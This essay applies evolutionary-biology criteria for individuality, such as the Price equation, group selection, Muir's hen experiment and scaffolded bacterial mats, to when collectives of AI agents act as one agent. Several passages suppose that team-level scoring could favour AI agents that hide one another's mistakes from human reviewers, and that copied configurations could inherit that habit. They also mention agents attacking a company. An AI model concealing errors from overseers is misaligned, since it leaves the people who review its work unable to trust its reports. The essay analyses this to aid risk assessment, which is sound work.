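# When a collection of interacting AI systems counts as a single agent: criteria from evolutionary biology

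## The question, and why evolutionary biology has an answer to offer

Groups of AI systems now work together on shared tasks, and people who assess their risks need to know whether to treat a group as one agent or many. A developer trains a model once, at great cost, and can then run as many copies as its computers will hold. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) describes this easy duplication as a fundamental fact about AI software and notes that developers can spread the cost of training over millions of copies. A thousand copies of a model acting together could be one agent or a thousand. A similar doubt arises when one copy works with software tools and a person who directs it.

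An assessor who tests only one copy may miss abilities and aims that appear only when the copies work together. Treating the thousand copies as one agent, however, may lead the assessor to credit them with a common plan that they do not have.

Evolutionary biologists have long faced the same kind of question about living things. An animal, for example, is a group of cells descended from organisms that lived alone. Biologists have worked out criteria for when a group of once-independent organisms has become one organism. They did not design these criteria for software, and some fit it badly, but the criteria are useful because they separate properties that people tend to treat as one when they call something an agent.

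### Vocabulary

A model is a trained AI program, made up of a large set of numbers (its parameters) and the code that uses them to turn an input into an output. An AI agent is one running copy of a model that pursues a task over many steps with tools, such as a web browser. A thousand such copies of one model count as a thousand AI agents but one model, and we can't tell from either number how many agents there are in the general sense. An agent in that sense is something whose behaviour people can predict well by ascribing to it goals that it pursues as circumstances change. This test comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Hammond and colleagues adopt it, ascribing goals to a system only when doing so helps predict what it will do.

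A collective is any set of interacting parts whose status as one agent is in question. The parts may be AI agents, tools, human operators, cells or insects. A bundle is a collective made of AI models, the software and tools around them, and the people who run them. The unit of assessment is the thing whose capabilities and goals a risk assessment examines. It may be a model, an AI agent, a collective or a bundle.

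### Three major transitions

A major transition is an evolutionary change in which things that could replicate independently before the change "can replicate only as part of a larger whole after it". The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry set out the idea in a 1995 book, and the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha quotes their definition in *The Major Transitions in Evolution – a philosophy-of-science perspective*.

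The oldest of three standard cases is the eukaryotic cell, the kind with a nucleus that makes up animals, plants and fungi. It arose when one simple cell engulfed another of a different species and the two went on living as one. The descendants of the engulfed cell are the mitochondria, which supply the larger cell with energy and can no longer live outside it.

Multicellular animals evolved later from single eukaryotic cells. On one well-known account, which Okasha reports, a cell divided and its daughters stayed attached, forming a clump of genetically identical cells. By a count he cites, multicellular life has arisen at least sixteen times. Colonies of ants, termites and honeybees repeat the pattern one level up, with multicellular animals as the members. Most insects in a colony have no offspring of their own and help raise those of the few that reproduce.

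Maynard Smith and Szathmáry also offered a broader definition, under which a major transition changes how living things store and transmit information. This definition includes the origins of the genetic code and human language. Szathmáry still defends using both definitions, arguing that a new way of transmitting information often has to come first. For example, the cells of a body could not specialise until a dividing cell could pass its type on to its daughters. Okasha would drop the informational definition, which he finds unclear and likely to group unlike events together. His narrower definition is the useful one for deciding when many things have become one, because language changed human societies enormously without making reproduction impossible outside them.

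Biologists also describe the end state in terms of fitness, roughly a unit's success in leaving descendants. According to *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, fitness after a transition belongs to the larger unit, and selection no longer acts on the parts individually. This is an idealisation, since selection among the genes inside a single animal continues and sometimes harms the animal.

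In 1997 the biologist David Queller divided the transitions by whether the parts are related. In fraternal transitions the parts are close relatives, as in animals and insect colonies. In egalitarian transitions they are unrelated and may belong to different species, as in the eukaryotic cell. Cooperation needs a different explanation in each case. A gene that makes a cell help its genetically identical neighbours is helping copies of itself, so it can spread even if the helper gets nothing. Unrelated partners lack this reason to cooperate and must gain in some other way. *Evolutionary Connectionism* attributes the original advantage mainly to economies of scale among relatives, and to complementary functions among unlike partners. Unlike partners also have to start being inherited together, for instance when a microbe passes from parent to offspring and stops spreading between unrelated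 hosts.

A thousand copies of one model resemble a group of relatives, and a model with its tools and its operator resembles a union of unlike partners. The resemblance to relatives is weaker than it looks. Shared genes favour cooperation because a gene that leads its carrier to help relatives also helps copies of itself spread. Copies of a model share their parameters because a developer copied a file, and that alone gives them no tendency to help one another. If they do cooperate, it is because of how the developer trained, selected or instructed them.

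### Individuals and agents

Whether a collective is an evolutionary individual and whether it is an agent are separate questions. An evolutionary individual is a unit that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits, so natural selection can act on it as a whole. A biologist studies a collective's ancestry and reproduction to find out whether it is an evolutionary individual, while an observer studies what it does to find out whether it is an agent.

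Biologists have some reason to link individuality with agency, because the two usually occur together in nature. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* uses a definition in which the parts of an individual coordinate "to achieve common reproductive goals", so having goals is part of being an individual. Okasha likewise includes a certain "autonomy" or "agency" in his rough definition of an organism.

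Outside biology, a system can easily behave like an agent without reproducing. Hammond and colleagues cite a swarm of simple construction robots, modelled on termites, that can build large structures with no central coordination. The swarm has no parents and no offspring, yet an observer can predict its behaviour rather well by supposing that it is trying to finish a structure. Companies are another example. In *Hierarchical Agency*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit treats them as agents composed of other agents. He concedes that he has no satisfactory account of what separates a real higher-level agent from a crowd of lower-level ones, and in practice he falls back on Dennett's test.

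Individuality is the harder standard for AI to meet. *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes work by the biologist Paul Rainey. It explains that a combination of humans and AI would count as an individual only if such combinations varied, reproduced and passed on their organisation in ways that let selection act on the combination as a whole. A programmer and a coding assistant can work very well together without meeting any of these conditions.

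### Unity of purpose

Biologists often write as if organisms had goals, saying for example that swallows fly south because they want to escape the cold. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, sets out when this is legitimate. A single trait can have a function, but only a whole organism can have a goal, so it is the meerkat, not its alarm behaviour, that "wants" to warn its companions. To infer an organism's goal from the functions of its traits, a biologist has to assume that the traits evolved because they contribute to the same end, the organism's fitness. Okasha calls this condition unity of purpose. Similarly, for a person to count as an agent, their goals have to be roughly consistent and their actions have to tend to further those goals.

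In two of his examples, the condition partly fails. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, males with a certain variant of the X chromosome produce no sperm that carry a Y chromosome, because genes on the X disrupt sperm formation. This leaves the male with far fewer viable sperm. The trait spread because it benefits the X chromosome, though it does not benefit the fly. In the other example, an ant infected by a parasitic liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. This benefits the fluke, which must get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. The ant's foraging still benefits the ant. A biologist who treats either animal as a fully unified agent will misinterpret what it does.

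The same reasoning applies to the members of a group as to the traits of an organism. According to Robert A. Wilson's review of Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha accepts a group as an agent only when it is like a superorganism, a group so well integrated that it works like a single organism. In other groups, the members' selfish interests break up this unity.

Wilson objects that the condition is unstable. A strict reading disqualifies most organisms, since many carry some genes that work against the rest. If the condition is read loosely, failing it no longer forces anyone to stop treating a thing as an agent, and people tolerate considerable disunity in one another before they do so. This seems right as a criticism of a yes-or-no test, but it is less of a problem for a risk assessor, who can ask how strongly the parts of a collective work against each other, and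 in which tasks. Okasha finds it plausible that being an organism is a matter of degree, so that lichens and honeybee colonies might be partly organisms. On that view, a collective can be agent-like while its parts remain agents too, and an assessor may have to examine both levels.

In an interview with Quanta Magazine (2026), Okasha stressed the distinction between organisms really being agents and only behaving as if they were. The distinction matters a great deal in philosophy, but someone who has to predict what a collective will do next can mostly leave the question open, because a collective that behaves in every respect as if it had a goal calls for the same precautions as one that has a goal.

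Natural selection explains why parts come to serve a whole. If groups whose members cooperate leave more descendant groups, cooperation can spread, provided that selection among groups outweighs selection among the members within each group (biologists compare the two with the Price equation). The start of the process is harder to explain. In a panel discussion reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Evolutionary biology offers new perspectives on designing AI*, the computer scientist Richard Watson called this difficulty the paradox of individuality. Selection on the parts cannot explain why they give up their independence, because doing so is not in their interest, and selection on the whole cannot explain it because the whole does not exist yet. In Okasha's account, however, joining must have brought the parts some short-term advantage.

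A history of selection does not show that the parts of a particular collective serve it now. The infected ant comes from a long line of ants whose climbing and foraging served ants, yet its own behaviour in the evenings serves a fluke. The lack of such a history also proves little, because engineers can build parts to serve a whole, as they did with the construction robots. The evidence has to come from present behaviour, and researchers can test this without an evolutionary history. One such test is causal abstraction, in which they check whether a simple model of a system gives the same results as a detailed one.

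### Capabilities and goals

Hammond and colleagues call a behaviour emergent when a system of interacting parts shows it but no part does alone. They distinguish emergent capabilities from emergent goals. Mound building is an emergent capability of a termite colony, because the colony builds mounds proficiently while a single termite may be unable to build one. It is also an emergent goal, because modelling the colony as having that goal predicts its behaviour very well, while it may be unreasonable to model a single termite that way.

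Their AI examples treat emergent capabilities and emergent goals separately. For capabilities, they describe narrow systems that plan research, predict the properties of molecules and synthesise chemicals. If joined into one automated workflow, these systems could design dangerous compounds far beyond the reach of any one of them. For goals, they give a hypothetical example of moderation bots on a social network that together shift users' political views, although each bot only filters content or tries to increase engagement. They call the whole discussion of emergence among advanced AI agents speculative. They wrote before OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, and at the time they knew of no example of collective agency among such agents.

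An assessor can find a dangerous capability in a collective of AI systems without first establishing that the collective is an agent. The chemistry workflow, for example, would be dangerous even if it had no goal of its own, because a human operator could supply one. Whether the collective is an agent matters for other questions, such as whether it will keep pursuing a goal when someone removes one of its parts or blocks one way of reaching that goal.

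### Four criteria

The biological work on major transitions yields four criteria for when a collective has become one:

- Selection acts on the group, in that collectives differ from one another and the differences affect which of them persist and multiply.
- The whole reproduces, giving rise to new collectives that inherit its traits.
- Some arrangement suppresses conflict by stopping parts from gaining at the expense of the whole.
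- The parts specialise and depend on one another, so that they do different jobs which only together serve the whole.

A collective can meet some of these criteria and fail others. Suppose a developer sets up a team of AI agents in which one plans, one writes code and one tests it, and then shuts the team down when the job is done. The members are specialised and depend on each other, but the team leaves no descendants.

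## Selection among groups and selection within them

A trait can spread through a population while becoming less common within every group in it. Altruism, for example, helps a group compete with other groups but puts the altruist at a disadvantage within its own, as Darwin knew. The Price equation, which George Price introduced in the early 1970s, expresses both effects on the same scale, and most of the later debate about group selection uses it.

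The Price equation requires only that the things it describes form a population, differ in some trait, and leave copies or offspring that can be traced back to them. The philosopher of biology Pierrick Bourrat notes in *Supplementary Material for Facts, Conventions, and the Levels of Selection* that Price wanted a theory of selection general enough for psychology, archaeology, politics and economics. The equation applies just as well to copies of AI agents.

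### The two-level Price equation

Suppose some members of a population are sharers, which give part of their resources to their group. The trait score is 1 for a sharer and 0 for any other member, so the average score is the proportion of sharers. A member's fitness is the number of copies of it in the next round.

If copying is faithful, the next round's average trait is this round's average with each member counted once for every copy it leaves. The change in the average trait, multiplied by mean fitness, equals the covariance of fitness with the trait. To calculate this covariance, one multiplies the difference between each member's fitness and the mean fitness by the difference between its trait and the mean trait, then averages these products over the population. The covariance is positive when members with the trait tend to leave more copies.

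Groups enter when we split each of these deviations in two: how far the member's group lies from the population average, and how far the member lies from its own group's average. Products that mix a group's deviation with a member's deviation cancel out, because deviations from a group's own average add up to zero within that group. This leaves one covariance between groups and one within them. For groups of equal size:

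mean fitness × change in the mean trait = covariance of group fitness with group trait + average within-group covariance of fitness with trait

In symbols, this is w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E[Cov(w, z)], where w and z are a member's fitness and trait, W and Z are the averages for its group, and E is the average over groups. Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, derive this version from a more general one with an extra term for traits that change between parent and offspring. This term is zero for copies of an AI agent if nobody retrains them or changes their instructions between rounds.

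### A worked example

Take two groups of ten AI agents, one with eight sharers and the other with two. The number of copies of each agent that run in the next round is 1, plus 2 times the proportion of sharers in its group, minus 0.5 if the agent is itself a sharer. Sharing therefore helps everyone in the group equally and costs the sharer half a copy. (Fractions of a copy are averages over many such groups.)

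| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Sharers at the start | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Copies per sharer | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Copies per non-sharer | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Mean copies per agent | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Sharers in the next round | 76.4% | 13.8% |

Mean fitness in the whole population is 1.75. The first group's mean fitness is 0.45 higher than that, and its proportion of sharers is 0.3 above average. The second group is below average by the same amounts, so the between-group covariance is 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.135. Within each group, sharers leave fewer copies than non-sharers, which gives a within-group covariance of -0.08. The two covariances sum to 0.055, and dividing by 1.75 gives a rise of about 0.031 in the proportion of sharers, from 50% to 53.1% of the population. Their proportion rises overall, although it falls in both groups, because the group that holds most of them grows faster.

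Even with the same rule for allotting copies, the result depends heavily on how the sharers are distributed. With five in each group, the groups don't differ, so the between-group term is zero and sharers fall to 42.9%. With all ten in one group, no member has an advantage over others in its group, and sharers rise to 71.4%.

The gain in the original example is also temporary. If the two groups stay separate and the rule stays the same, sharers reach 56.4% after the second round and 57.8% after the third, then drop to 56.6% after the fourth and keep falling. By then the first group makes up most of the population, so selection between groups has little effect, while non-sharers continue to become more common within that group. For sharing to last, something has to keep the groups different from one another or stop non-sharers from benefiting.

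Copying whole groups removes selection within them and gives the groups themselves descendants, which ordinary groups of altruists need not have. Suppose the developer runs an average of 2.2 copies of the first group and 1.3 of the second, with their members unchanged. The within-group term is then zero, and sharers rise to 57.7% in one round. In later rounds they approach 80%, the proportion in the faster-growing group.

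### By-products and contextual analysis

A well-known fault of the equation is that its between-group term can be positive even when agents have no effect on each other's fitness. Suppose that, instead of sharing, agents have a trait that benefits only themselves, so that each agent's fitness is 1 plus its own trait value. Agents with the trait leave two copies and the rest leave one, so the trait rises from 50% to 66.7% however the agents are grouped. But if eight of the agents with the trait are in one group and two are in the other, the between-group term is 0.09 and the within-group term is 0.16. If all ten are in one group, the whole effect, 0.25, appears as selection between groups.

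Okasha uses the term "cross-level by-product" for cases where a group does well only because its members do well separately. The Price equation can't distinguish this from a real effect of the group. Similarly, if a team of AI agents outperforms other teams only because the developer put the best agents in it, an assessor could mistake this for an effect of the team.

The usual remedy is contextual analysis, which Heisler and Damuth introduced in 1987. It is a statistical regression that estimates how much a member's fitness depends on its own trait and how much on the average trait of its group. In the sharing example, the coefficients are -0.5 for the agent's own trait and 2 for the group's. For the trait that benefits only its bearer, they are 1 and 0, so contextual analysis correctly shows no group effect.

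Multiplying each coefficient by the variance of its factor gives the amount of selection. For sharing, this is -0.125 for individual selection and 0.18 for group selection. The total is again 0.055, but the Price equation divided it into -0.08 within groups and 0.135 between groups. The results differ because contextual analysis counts everything a sharer loses by sharing as individual selection. In the Price equation, some of that loss lowers the between-group term, because a group with more sharers has more of these losses.

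Contextual analysis has its own problem cases, such as soft selection, in which every group leaves the same number of descendants and its members compete for a share of that number. Suppose each group of ten AI agents gets a fixed allowance of fifteen copies, and an agent's fitness is 1.5 plus its own trait minus the group's average. No group can outgrow another, so most researchers see no group selection here, and the Price equation gives a between-group term of zero. Contextual analysis, however, gives regression coefficients of 1 for the agent's own trait and -1 for the group's average, which implies a group effect of -0.09. Some biologists accept this result because an agent's fitness does depend on which group it is in.

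*Identifying Causes of Social Evolution* (2021) takes another case from Okasha, in which an organism is treated as a group of two gene copies. Organisms with two copies of gene variant A leave 4 reproductive cells, those with two copies of B leave 2, and those with one of each leave 3. Two of those 3 cells carry A, because A biases cell formation in its own favor. Each copy of A therefore leaves 2 descendants and each copy of B leaves 1, regardless of which variant it is paired with. The coefficient for the group is zero, so contextual analysis shows no selection between organisms, even though some leave more offspring than others. The Price equation shows selection at both levels.

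*Identifying Causes of Social Evolution* traces these disagreements to different assumptions about how fitness arises. In contextual analysis, a trait raises or lowers its bearer's fitness by a fixed amount, regardless of who else is in the group. In the Price equation, the trait makes its bearer better or worse at competing within the group. It can be hard to tell which assumption fits, as with the insects called water striders. Aggressive males get more matings, but females leave patches where males are aggressive, which hurts every male there. Biologists studied these insects with contextual analysis, but if the males on a patch compete for the remaining females, the Price equation's assumption may fit better. Because the data on traits and fitness are the same under both assumptions, only an experimental intervention can show which is right.

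The choice between the Price equation and contextual analysis may be easier for AI agents, because a developer often writes the rule that determines which agents run again. The Price equation is the better guide if each team has a fixed computing budget that its members compete for, while contextual analysis is better if each agent is rerun based on its own performance.

Neither method establishes causes by itself. Okasha and Otsuka stress that fitness and a trait can vary together because something else affects both. For example, a developer might give easier tasks to the teams with the most sharers. Those teams would score well and run again more often, and the between-group term would be positive even if sharing had done nothing. Heisler and Damuth likewise warn that their own method "alone cannot demonstrate causal relationships", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's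 *Notes to Units and Levels of Selection*.

### Genuine and arbitrary groups

Both methods assume that someone has already decided which agents belong together. An investigator could group a thousand AI agents by the machine they run on, the task they work on or the person who started them, and each grouping could give a different figure for group selection.

One can even calculate the same rise to 53.1% in the sharing example without considering groups, using only the average number of copies left by sharers (1.86) and non-sharers (1.64). Some philosophers conclude that the level at which selection acts is a matter of convention. Bourrat illustrates their view with Richard Dawkins's comparison of the choice of level to the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that viewers can see in either of two orientations.

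Bourrat thinks there is a fact of the matter, at least about which groups are genuine, and he proposes a test with two conditions. First, a trait of the group must differ from the sum or average of measurements taken on each part alone. An experimenter checks this by "plucking out" the parts. Suppose ten AI agents complete 20 tasks an hour in total when each runs alone, and 30 when they run together. The group's output is then more than an aggregate. If the total were 20 both times, describing the agents as a group would add nothing to describing them individually.

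Bourrat requires compositional stability as well as interaction, because the investigator may have drawn the group's boundary in the wrong place. Compositional stability means that groups made up of the same kinds of parts show the same group trait. If a second team with the same composition works at a different rate under the same conditions, completing 45 tasks an hour, its members are probably working with agents that the investigator left out. The investigator should then redraw the boundary until teams with the same composition behave alike.

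Bourrat distinguishes removing a part from substituting one part for another. Swapping a slow agent for a fast one shows how much a member's speed matters to an existing team. An assessor who only makes such swaps will miss whether the team matters to its members. If agents came to rely on one another so heavily that each did less alone and more with the others, while the team's total output stayed the same, contextual analysis would find the same balance of selection as before. On Bourrat's account, selection would have shifted towards the group.

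The test is easier to run on software than on animals. Biologists can take a swarm of bees apart, measure the bees and reassemble it, but cells isolated from an animal may die, or behave for some time as they did in the body. In those cases, biologists have to compare them with related cells that live alone. A developer can run an AI agent by itself, but choosing its task is difficult because an agent's behaviour may vary a good deal with its surroundings. Bourrat recommends measuring a part across the range of conditions it would normally meet outside the group, and comparing the whole spread of results.

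The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Bourrat's complaint about contextual analysis misses the method's purpose, because its inventors meant it as a tool for empirical work and left scientists to decide what the relevant populations and groups are. This is a fair defence of the tool, but an assessor who faces an unfamiliar collective of AI agents has no established practice to draw on, and Bourrat's two conditions at least specify what to measure. *What are the 'levels' in levels of selection?* proposes a weaker test, under which multilevel selection occurs whenever parts sit inside collectives and both undergo selection separately. It treats how tightly a collective is organised as a different question. If that is right, evidence that a developer selects among teams does not show that any team is organised like an organism.

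### An experiment with hens

Selection of whole groups can change behaviour quickly. Hens that live several to a cage peck one another, sometimes to death, and farmers trim their beaks to limit the damage. In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, the animal geneticist William Muir (1996) reported an attempt to solve this problem by breeding. Starting in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns, he housed the daughters of each father together in one cage and kept or rejected each family as a whole. For comparison, he maintained an unselected line with about as many breeding birds and housed those hens one to a cage.

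Annual mortality in the selected line fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. It was 9.1% in the comparison line, where hens had no cage-mates to attack them. Average survival in the selected line rose from 169 to 348 days of the year, with most of the improvement coming by the third generation. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 a year, and total egg mass from 5.1 to 13.4 kg, while the average weight of an egg stayed the same. Most of the increase in eggs came from hens living longer, but the laying rate also rose, from 52 to 68 eggs per hundred hen-days. Muir suggested that trimming these birds' beaks would not reduce deaths further.

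Selection among cages was more powerful because each cage held a family. Sisters resemble one another, so cages of sisters differ more than cages of random hens would. Similarly, the sharers gained most when all ten were in one group. The improvement in survival could also have been a by-product of general hardiness, because Muir's procedure would have favoured a family of hardier hens even if they were no gentler. But mortality in the crowded cages fell to the level of hens living alone, as one would expect if killings among cage-mates had almost stopped.

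Muir's comparison line does not show what would have happened if he had picked the best individual layers in shared cages. Bourrat, drawing on this and later work, explains that this tends to go badly because the hens with the highest individual yields are often aggressive ones that lay well by monopolising the food. Breeding from them produces more aggressive hens. Choosing the best cages takes into account each hen's effect on the others and leads to a much higher overall yield after a few generations.

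### Individual and team reward in AI

In Muir's experiment, a person chose which birds to breed from, and AI developers similarly choose which agents, or configurations of agents, to keep and run again. Before that, they train the underlying models, often by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm strengthens behaviours that earn a high numerical score, the reward. Training is selection only by analogy, because it changes an existing model's behaviour and produces no population of offspring. But it raises the same issue of whether to score the individual or the group.

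Suppose the number of copies in the sharing example is the reward, and one agent in a team of ten starts to share. It gains 0.2 by raising the proportion of sharers by a tenth but gives up 0.5, so its own reward falls by 0.3. Training on individual reward will therefore weaken sharing. But the team's average reward rises by 0.15, so training every agent on that average will strengthen sharing. A developer can also blend the two rewards, in which case sharing raises an agent's reward if the team's average makes up more than two-thirds of the blend.

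Team reward has a drawback, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. Each of the nine teammates can also move the team's average by 0.15, so the algorithm has to infer from the combined result which agent's behaviour helped. In a team of a hundred, one agent's choice moves the average by only 0.015. An agent that contributes nothing still receives nearly the full reward, and training may be slow to correct it.

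Sharing parameters does not remove the conflict for copies of a single model. Common training methods reinforce each copy's actions according to the reward assigned to that copy. If the rewards are individual, training will lead all ten copies to contribute less than they could.

The Google DeepMind-led review *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) connects such training problems with the major transitions. It describes dilemmas in which nobody gains by cooperating alone but everyone would gain by switching together. In the sharing example, which is one of these, each agent gets 1 if nobody shares, a lone sharer gets 0.7, and each agent gets 2.5 if all ten share. According to the review, competition among higher-level units favours those that can arrange their parts' experience so that the parts face a single joint choice, in which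 cooperating is better.

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues conclude that a higher-level process can bring the incentives of lower-level parts into line, and they point to several attempts to do this in machine learning. Researchers have let mixtures of incentives evolve until agents cooperated, built one agent out of sub-agents that compete for credit, and trained a global agent to shape the rewards of a group of selfish learners. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues also find that cooperation designed by hand tends to be brittle and to carry over poorly to new situations. Their evidence, which comes largely from games and simulated worlds, shows that developers can train a group to serve a common score, but not how often they do so with the agents they now deploy.

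A developer's choice of what to keep can have similar effects without further training. Suppose a company tests many AI agents in mixed teams, ranks them by individual score and keeps the top tenth. It may end up with agents that do well at their teammates' expense, for instance by claiming the easy tasks, just as a farmer may end up with aggressive hens. If the company instead ranks whole teams and reruns the best ones with the same models, instructions and division of roles, it copies groups intact. No member can then gain on another from one round to the next, as in the version of the example where sharers reached 57.7%.

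Selection on a team's score favours whatever raises that score. Under such selection, Muir's hens stopped killing one another, which was good for both the hens and the farmer. In a team of AI agents, the same kind of selection could favour members that hide one another's mistakes from a human reviewer, if hidden mistakes don't lower the team's score. An assessor therefore needs to know from the developer whether agents were scored individually or as teams, and what they were scored on.

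## Whether the whole reproduces and passes on its traits

A biologist who asks whether a collective has become one individual will want to know whether it leaves descendants that resemble it. A collective may do so only because someone outside arranges it. Muir filled each new set of cages with hens himself, but a successful cage still led to more cages like it, so the cages changed over the generations much as a population of animals would.

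### Lewontin's three conditions

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions. The members of a population differ (variation), their differences affect how well they survive and reproduce (differences in fitness), and offspring resemble their parents in fitness (inheritance). Lewontin pointed out that this logic holds at every level of biological organisation, so the members can be genes, cells, animals or groups.

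To apply the conditions to a collective, we test the whole rather than its parts. For teams of AI agents, we check whether the teams differ as teams, whether those differences affect which teams the developer runs again, and whether new teams resemble the ones they came from. Many teams meet the first two conditions, but the third, inheritance, can fail even when the developer copies every agent perfectly.

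When the developer in the sharing example copied both teams whole, sharers rose from 50% to 57.7% of all agents. Suppose the developer instead starts the same number of new teams, but takes only half of each new team's members from its parent team and the rest from a common pool in which half the agents are sharers. Descendants of the team with eight sharers then average 6.5 sharers, descendants of the team with two average 3.5, and the overall proportion rises to only 53.9%. If all the members come from the pool, the proportion stays at 50%, because the better team still has more successors but they inherit nothing from it.

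The gain in sharers depends on heritability, biologists' term for the fraction of a parent team's difference from the average that its offspring keep. Heritability was 1, one half and zero in the three cases, and the gain shrank in proportion.

### Counting members and counting groups

John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler observed in 1988 that biologists use "group selection" in two senses. In the first, called multilevel selection 1 (MLS1), a group's fitness is the number of new members its members produce, usually averaged per member, and the traits under study belong to the members. In the second, MLS2, a group's fitness is the number of daughter groups it produces, and the traits belong to the groups. The debate about altruism mostly concerns MLS1, and group fitness is also defined this way in the two-level Price equation.

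Counting members and counting groups can give different results. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* describes Okasha's example of two groups that each leave twelve daughters, the first in four groups of three and the second in three groups of four. The two parent groups do equally well if we count members, but the first does better if we count groups. A developer would create the same ambiguity by replacing one team of AI agents with four teams of three and another with three teams of four.

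Okasha claims that in a major transition, the measure of a group's fitness shifts from how many members it produces to how many new groups it produces. When cells first stick together in clumps, a clump does well because its cells divide often. After the transition, the number of cells is a poor guide to success. An elephant, for example, has far more cells than a mouse but leaves far fewer young. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* calls this influential view the "fitness decoupling" model. *Stabilizing multicellularity through ratcheting* likewise associates a completed transition with group fitness that biologists can no longer define in terms of the parts.

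*The genetical theory of multilevel selection* offers a way to reconcile the counts by measuring success as the expected long-term genetic contribution to future generations. A group's contribution is the sum of its members' contributions, so adding up these contributions over daughter individuals or over daughter groups always gives the same answer. On this view, a group's success never separates from its members' success, but a transition may change which short-term count better predicts the long-term result. This claim is weaker than Okasha's, but the practical difference remains, since a developer who wants more of a successful team must still decide whether to add agents or launch another team.

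### Ecological scaffolding

The paradox of individuality also applies to reproduction, since selection among groups requires groups that already reproduce. In an essay for the magazine *Max Planck Research*, Rainey (2023) argues that biologists miss the solution by looking only inside the evolving organism. The surroundings can supply the means of reproduction that the groups lack. Rainey and others call such an outside structure a scaffold.

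*Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality* gives the standard picture, in which cells live in separate patches with limited resources and rarely move between them. A few cells land in an empty patch, multiply and use up its food. Occasionally, a few cells from a patch that still holds living cells move to another empty patch. The new population descends from these few founders and so resembles the one they left. Patches therefore vary, differ in how many new patches they colonise, and pass on their traits, although no cell has any adaptation for living in a group. Selection among patches can then favour cells that do badly in the short run, such as slow-growing cells that make the food last until the next chance to disperse.

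A scaffold can change. *Individuality Through Ecology* considers an extended model in which cells modify the environment that later becomes their scaffold. Rainey also expects selection acting on the whole group to make its parts more dependent on one another, until the group can reproduce without outside help. An assessor could therefore check whether a collective would keep reproducing if the outside arrangement disappeared, or would stop at once, as Muir's cages would have.

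People can also build scaffolds on purpose. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* discusses using contrived environments to engineer a transition from the top down, and *The role of the ecological scaffold* notes that, in practice, people often impose selection on the number of daughter groups.

### Experiments with bacterial mats

Rainey's group has built such a scaffold in the laboratory for *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a common soil bacterium. In an unshaken tube of broth, the cells soon run short of oxygen below the surface. Some mutants make a cellulose glue, stay attached after they divide, and form a mat at the surface, where there is oxygen. Making the glue slows a cell's growth, so cells that stop making it grow faster within the mat. As these cells multiply, the mat weakens and eventually collapses.

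In an experiment published in 2014, Katrin Hammerschmidt, Rainey and colleagues made mats compete, replacing lineages that died out with copies of surviving ones. In one life cycle, they removed the cheats and started each new mat from glue-making cells. In the other, they started each new mat from the cheats, so a lineage survived only if its mat produced cheats and those cheats gave rise to new glue-makers. The cheats here served as reproductive cells and the mat as the body.

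When the cheats were part of the life cycle, the mats became better at producing new mats while their cells became worse at multiplying, as Okasha's account would lead one to expect. Selection also produced a genetic switch that made the change between the two cell types more reliable. Neither happened when the researchers removed the cheats.

In a 2020 follow-up, Caroline Rose and colleagues kept the two-phase life cycle but let cells from different lineages mix and compete while dispersing. Selection then favoured fast-growing cells at the expense of the mats' ability to reproduce. A scaffold apparently has to keep lineages apart between generations as well as within them, which is also why drawing new team members from a common pool weakened selection on teams.

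These experiments show that a group can begin to evolve as a unit before it has its own way of reproducing, and that it can then evolve one. They are weaker evidence about how animals began, because the researchers decided when a mat had died and moved the cells to new tubes.

### Copying an agent configuration

A developer can act as a scaffold for a team of AI agents, as Rainey's group did for the mats. The team's configuration specifies its models, instructions, tools, stored memory and division of roles. Suppose the developer tries several configurations, keeps the one that scores best, and launches a few edited copies of it. The edits supply variation, the scoring supplies differences in fitness, and the copied files supply inheritance. The configuration as a whole then meets all three of Lewontin's conditions.

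Some AI systems already help produce their own successors. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents modify their own code, test the resulting variants and keep successful changes for later generations. Unlike in most biological inheritance, an agent can pass on what it has learned. Lo and Zhao use a mathematical model to compare natural selection alone, selection with inherited learning, and a process in which agents also generate several variants of themselves and keep the best.

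In their model, each individual picks one of two actions, and only one of the actions succeeds in a given generation. If the first action succeeds with probability p, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when a proportion p of its members choose it, since a lineage that always made the same choice would eventually die out. When a proportion f choose it instead, the loss in expected log growth per generation is

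p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

With p at 0.8 and f at 0.5, the loss is 0.19, so the typical growth factor is about 18% smaller. Raising f to 0.65, halfway to its best value, cuts the loss to 0.05. Natural selection alone can take arbitrarily long to remove the loss if the best type is rare at the start, because it can only spread types that already exist. With inherited learning, the time needed no longer depends on how common the best type is at the start. Generating variants is faster still if learning is effective enough, and on the easiest problems each doubling of the number of variants adds roughly the same amount to the rate of improvement.

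Lo and Zhao find that when a developer evaluates agents against the wrong target, searching through more variants leads the agents to the wrong behaviour faster, while their measured performance keeps improving. This result comes from a simple model, but it applies to the team whose members hide mistakes from a reviewer. If the developer copies the team's whole configuration, including its memory of which reports passed review, later teams can start with the habit of hiding mistakes.

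Unlike animals, configurations can also lose what they inherited when a developer puts a better model into every team at once. The teams then share a part that none got from its parent, and some differences between lineages may disappear. An assessor therefore needs to know which parts of a configuration survive such upgrades. The instructions and stored memory may preserve more of a team's history than the models do.

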